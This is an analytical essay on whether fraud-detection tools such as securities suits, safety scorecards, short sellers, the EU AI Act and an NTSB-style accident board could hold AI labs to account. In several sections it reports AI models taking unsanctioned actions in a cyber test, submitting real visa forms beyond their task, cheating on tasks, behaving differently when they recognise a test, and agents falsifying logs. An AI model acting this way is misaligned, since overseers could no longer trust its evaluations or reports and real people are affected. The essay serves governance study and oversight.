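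Subscribers to Claude Max, Anthropic's most expensive personal plan, have also used consumer law, suing over a promise of "5x or 20x more usage". In November 2026 a judge dismissed some of the claims but let the main ones proceed, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says*. According to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*, the judge found the advertising "plausibly misleading", which means only that the case can go forward. These customers paid for a stated quantity and could compare it with what they received. Few safety claims are as easy to measure, and few customers could show that they paid more because of one.

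### Europe, customers, lawmakers and staff

The European Union can impose much larger fines than SB 53 allows. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for developers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lab with €10 billion in revenue could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and in serious cases restrict the model or order it off the European market.

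Labs that signed the EU's code of practice have agreed on what compliance involves, including reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Meta did not sign, and Kodama and Chen note that it must show compliance by other means. The Commission does not appear to have fined a frontier lab under these rules yet. A critic who finds a violation can report it to the Commission, but cannot force the Commission to act or easily learn whether it did.

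Customers who leave could punish a lab faster than any regulator could, but large customers don't always push for caution. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract earlier in 2026 because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, which it feared could include autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Governments have also acted without waiting for a law or a verdict. In June 2026, days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the company to suspend it, citing national security. Losing a flagship product overnight is a far heavier penalty than any fine in California's SB 53. But the department was responding to what the model could do, not to a critic's finding that Anthropic had misled anyone. Critics have had more visible influence on legislation. California's law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois, and New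 York's will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

Staff can put pressure on a lab because researchers are scarce and can take their skills to a competitor. OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause in 2024 within days of the leak, although it was also facing bad press. But the same competition between labs also weakens employees' influence. Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had joined for the company's reputation on safety, told a newspaper that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead, according to the website The State of AI.

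### Do public grades change anything?

A scorecard condenses hundreds of pages into something a customer or a legislator can use. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected public evidence on nine companies up to June 3 and sent each of them a survey. It organised the material under 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts gave letter grades in the areas they knew. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the areas, counting an A as 4.0 and a C as 2.0.

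| Company | Winter 2025 grade | Summer 2026 grade | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The broad ranking is more informative than small changes in the letter grades. A C+ is worth 2.3 and the institute evidently rounds scores down, so OpenAI missed its previous C+ by 0.02. Slightly higher marks from two or three experts would have preserved it. The experts could also weigh the indicators in each area however they liked, and their individual grades are confidential.

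The main weakness is the evidence. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, has to assume their official reports are truthful, and finds it hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety. A lab that misleads the public skilfully could therefore score well. One indicator is whether a company answered the survey, and four of the nine did not.

SaferAI's main funder, Jaan Tallinn, is an investor in Anthropic, and the Future of Life Institute's index does not settle whether SaferAI favours the company. Anthropic comes first on both scorecards, but they are not fully independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its section on safety frameworks, and Tallinn co-founded the institute. The index could also be biased against OpenAI, because one of its seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, an advocacy group that OpenAI subpoenaed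 in 2025. The institute says it chose experts without conflicts of interest. Neither connection shows that anyone graded unfairly, but readers cannot check without the individual marks.

There is little evidence that a grade has changed a lab's conduct. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe are a likelier reason for the new framework than Meta's grade. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also published fuller frameworks in the same period. No law required the companies to pledge to pause by themselves if their models became too dangerous, and the index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped those pledges. A company with low grades may also find it easier to stop cooperating than to improve. xAI, which had answered every earlier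 survey, ignored this one and fell to an F.

The security company Gray Swan grades behaviour instead of documents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in early December 2026, measures, among other things, how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The first results showed large differences between models.

A business choosing an agent could use such results, so unlike a grade for governance, they may affect sales. A lab could train its models to behave well only in the tracker's scenarios. Many recent models can also detect when they are being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. The tracker is too new to have had any visible effect.

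### When is a false safety claim securities fraud?

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. U.S. securities fraud law already applied to its private share sales, but a listing creates many buyers and a daily price for measuring their losses.

Shareholders who sue over a false or half-true statement must prove that it was material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. They must also prove that the company knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, that they relied on it, and that they lost money because of it, usually when the truth came out and the share price fell. Courts generally presume that the price of widely traded shares reflected the company's public statements, so shareholders can show reliance without having read the system card.

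Suppose a listed lab tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before its staff use it, but its executives know they skipped the tests for the latest one. If the shares drop 10% when a newspaper reveals this, shareholders have a strong case, because the statement was specific and the executives knew it was false. If the lab had said only that it was "committed to responsible development", shareholders would probably lose, because judges assume that investors ignore general assurances that any company might give, which lawyers call puffery. And if the news left the share price unchanged, shareholders would have no loss to recover, even if the lie was serious.

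Most statements in a lab's risk report are opinions, such as the judgment that a risk is low. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, an honest opinion can still be misleading if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A lab that called a risk low without mentioning that its own reviewers thought the tests were inadequate might have a legal problem.

Boeing's statements about the 737 MAX show how a safety assurance can become a securities case. After one of the aircraft crashed in 2018, Boeing told the public that the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The statement looked like puffery, but according to the SEC, Boeing already knew that part of the flight control system posed a continuing safety problem and had begun to redesign it. A second aircraft crashed months later. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting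 them. The SEC needed to show only negligence, because it can use parts of the law that private shareholders cannot.

Anthropic said in August that AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2." Even someone who thinks this statement hid how close the company was to two would have a poor fraud case. Investors might well have welcomed a higher figure as a sign of faster progress. Fraud suits compensate people who paid too much, and playing down a danger that is also a selling point does not obviously raise the price. Securities law is more useful when a lab overstates what its models or safeguards can do.

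### What the listing adds

Anthropic faces a stricter kind of liability for its prospectus, the document that offers its shares for sale. If a registration statement is materially false, people who bought shares issued under it can generally sue the company without proving that it knew the statement was false. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the filing has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including "existential risks to humanity". The State of AI argues that such warnings used to have no downside for Anthropic and even helped its brand, but that the company is legally liable for them in a prospectus.

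The warnings also protect the company, because investors cannot easily claim that it deceived them about a danger it described at length. But courts have recognised that a company can still mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Outside critics could look for such cases by comparing each warning in a lab's filings with the incidents on record.

Now that it is listed, Anthropic must also publish quarterly and annual reports, which its chief executive and finance chief must certify. This should answer one earlier complaint. According to the Chinese report *大空头Eisman质疑Anthropic"非常刻意"隐瞒最新财报，AI安全叙事遭遇信任危机* (鲍), Steve Eisman, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, called it "very deliberate" that the October 26 prospectus contained accounts only up to June. He cited figures showing that quarterly revenue growth had since slowed from 144%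 to 45%.

The new reports will contain more about money than about safety. Since 1977 the SEC has been able to punish companies for false accounts without proving intent, which Karpoff and colleagues explain had been difficult to prove. That power covers a company's books and financial controls, but there is no equivalent for its system cards.

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to supervise the company. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, such suits rarely succeed, but judges have allowed some to proceed against boards that made no serious effort to monitor a central safety risk. Boeing's directors settled one in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Shareholders who together own at least $2 million of its stock can sue if the directors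 ignore that duty, though judges give directors wide discretion over that balance.

Voting gives Anthropic's shareholders almost no influence. Law360 reports that the prospectus warns they may struggle to replace directors. According to Fortune, a trust whose members may not directly own Anthropic stock elects most of the board, and a single share controlled by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The arrangement is meant to stop investors who want less spending on safety from voting the board out, but it also stops investors who are angry about a safety failure. Shareholders can still exert pressure through the share price, which affects how cheaply the company can raise money and how much its employees' stock is worth.

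Short sellers can now profit from finding faults at a company whose whole business, unlike Google's or Meta's, is frontier AI. At first they may have trouble borrowing shares, since Anthropic's base offering was only about 5% of the company. They will also look for faults that move the share price, so an exaggerated claim about customers or computing costs is a better target than a weak argument about biological weapons, unless the weak argument is likely to bring a large fine or a government order.

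Published criticism from the market so far fits that expectation. Before the listing, one research firm valued Anthropic at $150 billion, when the market was expecting nearly $2 trillion, and called the offering an "unprecedented test of investor gullibility", according to Slashdot's *Research Firm Calls Anthropic's Upcoming IPO 'Unprecedented Test of Investor Gullibity'* (2026). The firm objected to the price, not to Anthropic's safety claims. No short seller appears to have published a report on those claims in the first two weeks of trading, and no shareholder seems to have sued.

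The shares have meanwhile moved a great deal for other reasons. They fell from the offer price of $83 to a low of $76 on November 24, which analysts quoted in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price* (Tangermann, 2026) blamed on the high valuation and doubts about spending on data centres. By December 4 the shares were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune. A fall of 0.62%, the average after an environmental violation, would be impossible to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading in a stock this volatile.

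## Where does the comparison with corporate fraud fail?

Investors and courts punish a company once they can see that it misled them. They may never be able to see whether the most important claims about AI safety were misleading, because those claims concern disasters that have not happened. Several objections to using fraud research as a guide to AI labs rest on this difference, and others rest on the small number of labs or the way the models behave.

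### Forecasts without a standard

A company that reports revenue it never earned has broken a written rule, and two accountants who see the same invoices will usually agree that it did. Safety claims are often much vaguer. In its August risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that it had failed to notice. It supported this with four narrower arguments, which it thought made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one chance in 20, while another may take it to mean one in 10,000, and there is no standard for how much evidence either figure needs. Four weak arguments can together make a strong case, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason.

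But financial accounts contain more guesswork than this contrast suggests. A bank has to estimate how many of its loans will go unpaid, and its auditor checks whether the method and the data behind the estimate are reasonable. Accounting standards also had to be invented, and Americans wrote most of theirs only after the crash of 1929. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues for a similar path for AI, with independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator controlled by the White House.

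Standards could specify which tests a lab must run and how it reports them, which would make much of the evidence as easy to check as an invoice. They would do less to make estimates of the chance of a catastrophe checkable. A bank learns within a few years how many loans went bad and can correct its forecasting method, but nobody can correct an estimate of catastrophic risk that way.

### Warnings that nothing confirms

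A company that commits fraud often ends up restating its accounts or going bankrupt, which shows everyone that its critics were right.

Suppose a critic believes that a lab runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year, while the lab puts the risk at 0.1%. The chance of ten years passing without a catastrophe is 90% if the critic is right and 99% if the lab is right. Ten such years would therefore favour the lab only slightly, and it would take about 330 of them for the evidence to favour the lab by 20 to 1. A critic who exaggerates the risk tenfold is as unlikely to be proved wrong as a lab that understates it.

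Critics can use smaller failures to test the assumptions behind a forecast, without waiting for the catastrophe it predicts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). METR's review of four companies documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports.

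In another case, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the department processed none of them. The episode shows that such models do not always stay within their task, but it is hard to say how much it should raise anyone's estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. The objection is therefore right about the size of the worst risks, but it mostly does not apply to claims about how current models behave.

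### Nobody collects on a catastrophe

Short sellers can afford months of research because they profit when the share price falls. The table compares two bets by an investor who sells $1 million of shares short for a year. In both, the investor estimates the odds correctly, and the share price rises by 10% if nothing happens.

| | Accounting fraud | Rare disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it comes out or happens this year | 40% | 1% |
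| Fall in the share price if it does | 60% | 90% |
| Investor's gain if it does | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Investor's loss if it doesn't | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of research and of borrowing the shares | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Average result | $80,000 profit | $190,000 loss |

For the fraud, the average profit is 0.4 × $600,000 − 0.6 × $100,000 − $100,000 = $80,000. For the disaster, it is 0.01 × $900,000 − 0.99 × $100,000 − $100,000 = −$190,000. The investor is right that the disaster is a serious danger, but still loses money on average by betting on it.

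A different bet can offer a higher expected profit. Suppose the market puts the chance of the disaster at one in 1,000, so someone is willing to sell a contract for $100,000 that pays $100 million if it happens. At the true odds of one in 100, the contract is worth $1 million on average, which leaves a profit of $900,000. But an investor who buys one every year for ten years has a 90% chance of losing the money every time, and few backers would be that patient. The seller must also be able to pay after the disaster. If the chance of that is only one in ten, the average profit falls to zero.

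An investor who bets against a fraudulent company profits from publishing the evidence, because the share price falls. An investor who holds a contract that pays $100 million if an AI disaster happens can lose money by publishing, because the report may persuade the lab to fix the danger. If the report cuts the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the contract's average payout falls from $1 million to $500,000. If the disaster would have done $100 billion of damage, the same report prevents an average of $500 million of harm, and the investor receives none of that.

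An investor could instead bet that a listed lab's shares will fall when a false claim about its tests comes out. This helps only with lies that investors care about, and share prices have tended not to fall much over harm to third parties. The objection holds almost completely for catastrophic risk itself, so prizes, levies, donors or governments will have to fund the search for such risks.

### Finding out too late

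Investors usually learn of a fraud after they have bought shares at a false price, but a court can still order the company to repay money. No court could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic.

Detection also deters misconduct before it causes harm. Factories in Gujarat polluted less once their auditors reported accurately, and accounting fraud seems to have become less common where Congress introduced rewards for whistleblowers. Similarly, a lab has a reason to run a test if it expects outsiders to find out when it skips one.

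Deterrence affects only people who suspect they are doing something wrong, so a lab that sincerely trusts weak safeguards will carry on. Brundage and colleagues observe that rigorous oversight in many industries began only after major disasters, and that avoiding the worst AI risks will take more foresight. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes. To prevent irreversible harm, someone has to check the model before the lab releases it, or even before its staff use it, and someone needs the power to delay that step. The fraud studies offer little guidance here because they examine misconduct that was already under way.

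### A handful of labs

An accounting firm that loses a client can approach thousands of other companies, while an evaluator of frontier models can approach perhaps half a dozen labs. If an evaluator divided its work equally among five labs and fell out with one, it would lose a fifth of its work, and the other four would probably hear about the quarrel.

Labs also depend on evaluators, because few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth and people would notice if a lab dropped an evaluator after a bad review. METR called the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, and by October METR had better access to the company than before. No lab is known to have shut out an evaluator over a finding, but some agreements have let labs withdraw without anyone announcing it, so a case could have gone unnoticed.

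A law could guarantee evaluators some work. OpenAI has endorsed a plan to make outside reviews compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. But compulsory review would not protect any particular evaluator if each lab could choose its own. The small number of labs is therefore a weakness for evaluators, and the remedy is to have someone other than the labs choose them. Having so few labs is almost an advantage for critics who work from public documents, because one person can read most of what the leading labs publish.

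### Secrets that protect the public

A company that hides a loss from its shareholders protects only its managers, but a lab that discovers how to get its model to help with biological weapons protects everyone by keeping the method secret, at least until it has fixed the flaw.

American bank examiners face a similar problem, and they keep their ratings secret partly because news of a bad one could start a run. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times the average for similar banks, and its depositors knew nothing about them. The secrecy delayed a panic, but it also shielded the bank's managers and supervisors from some difficult questions.

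AI labs should limit what they keep secret. The public does not need the wording of a jailbreak or the design of a safety filter, but a lab rarely has a public-safety reason to hide that an incident happened, that it skipped a test, or how long a repair took. When a lab does withhold evidence, its reviewers can still describe what is missing, as METR did in October. If labs and reviewers do this, little of this objection remains.

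### Models that recognise a test

A model may notice that it is being tested and behave differently, whereas a company's accounts stay the same whoever reads them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

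A model that suspects it is being tested may not change its behaviour, but there is some direct evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

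Evidence from OpenAI points the other way. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled similar warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the explanation was right or wrong.

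The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The line that peralice added told the model that it was in a test, and also revealed that the test was about behaviour. If the results depend on the model's guess about the test's purpose, a correct guess could hide a fault and a wrong one could make the model look worse than it is. A reader then can't correct for this by discounting every good result by the same amount.

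Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when AISI and Anthropic revisited the kind of test in which Mythos 5 had misbehaved. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because they were trained better or because they are better at recognising tests.

One famous case of corporate misconduct did involve a product that could detect a test. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference in 2014 by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving, and the company admitted the deception the next year.

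Hsu and Arnesen did something similar when they compared tests with real use. But anyone can borrow a car to test it, while only the lab has records of how its customers' agents behave. Apollo Research (2026) suggests another method, giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings. They could then look for signs that the model recognises a test without writing that down, and alter its internal signals during a test to see whether its behaviour changes.

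Volkswagen's engineers knew they had built software to cheat emissions tests, so insiders could expose the lie. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone at the lab intending it. An honest lab may then publish a misleading result, and no whistleblower can correct it because nobody knows it is misleading. Research on catching dishonest people offers little help here. Outsiders need data from real use and better ways to look inside the model.

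### Where the comparison holds best

These objections matter little when a lab conceals an incident, breaks a written commitment or falsely claims to have run a test. These are all facts about the past that somebody at the lab knows, and there are usually records. A critic can prove them without estimating the chance of a catastrophe or waiting for one, and can usually publish the proof without helping an attacker. A model's ability to recognise tests is also irrelevant to whether the lab ran one.

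As with fraud, people whose job is something else often reveal such failures. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that several jurisdictions already have official reporting rules, but the public did not learn of recent incidents through them. Even if Anthropic had not disclosed the visa applications, the State Department would still have had 20 unfinished forms.

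A lab can avoid breaking commitments by making fewer of them. It could also keep every promise, report every incident and describe its tests accurately, and still release a dangerous model because the tests were poor. Critics who looked only for misleading disclosures would find nothing wrong.

### Would an accident investigator be a better model?

Aviation has long experience with disasters in which nobody lied. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that after the summer's break-ins, experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. The usual model for such an agency is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which some critics of the August investigation at OpenAI also had in mind.

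An AI lab can cut off the people investigating it, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can enter a crash site, take the wreckage, inspect records and compel testimony, and it chooses its own questions. The board also investigates near-disasters. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and nobody died. About a month later, the board reported that four bolts meant to secure the panel appeared to have been missing. When Boeing gave reporters details of the investigation without permission that June, the board cut off the company's access to its information and kept its own power to subpoena Boeing.

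According to METR, a thorough AI investigation would require outsiders to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, The Decoder reports. Ideally, they would also see what happens when the lab leaves out parts of the training data. METR expects such an investigation to take weeks or months. The three investigators at OpenAI in August had six days and could not run the main model.

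No current rule would have given them more. GovAI notes that the EU's reporting rules do not require an independent outside investigation, and California's did not cover the Hugging Face attack. In October the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process, according to Hoefer. Such a process could help investigators decide where to look, but it would not replace an investigation.

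The NTSB can recommend changes, but it cannot fine an airline or ground a plane. Its recommendations go mostly to the aviation regulator, which must respond but may refuse. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI, so an AI board would address many of its recommendations to the labs themselves.

The board also relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help during an investigation, and critics have long worried that this lets those companies influence the result. An AI board would have the same problem, since the people who understand a frontier model best work for the lab. The board is not fully independent of politics either. President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in 2025, before Brown's term ended.

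The board may also disappoint people who want the labs punished, because American law bars its conclusions about the cause of an accident from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. This encourages witnesses to be candid, but victims have to prove their case separately. The law also lets the board publish a transcript of relevant cockpit conversation but not the recording, a compromise that could suit a lab's sensitive material. Part of the board's purpose is to share what it learns. AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026) reports that Warren Randolph, a board official, stressed the board's need to share data when he spoke to a business aviation audience in November 2026.

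Thorough investigations are slow. The second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first, before Indonesian investigators, with help from the NTSB, had finished their final report. A major crash investigation often takes a year or two, and a lab can release several models in that time. An AI board would therefore have to publish early findings, and it could do nothing if the first accident were irreversible.

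Investigators of AI accidents would also need better evidence. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders, but labs largely decide which logs to keep, and OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of some of their logs. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to investigate after an incident. Congress could require labs to keep complete logs and to preserve any model involved in an accident, so that investigators could run it again.

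An accident board would be much better than a short seller at explaining why a model misbehaved, and it could examine an honest lab as easily as a dishonest one. But AI incidents can be much harder to recognize than plane crashes. Nobody would have called in investigators over the German wiki in June, when the agents' posts looked like spam.
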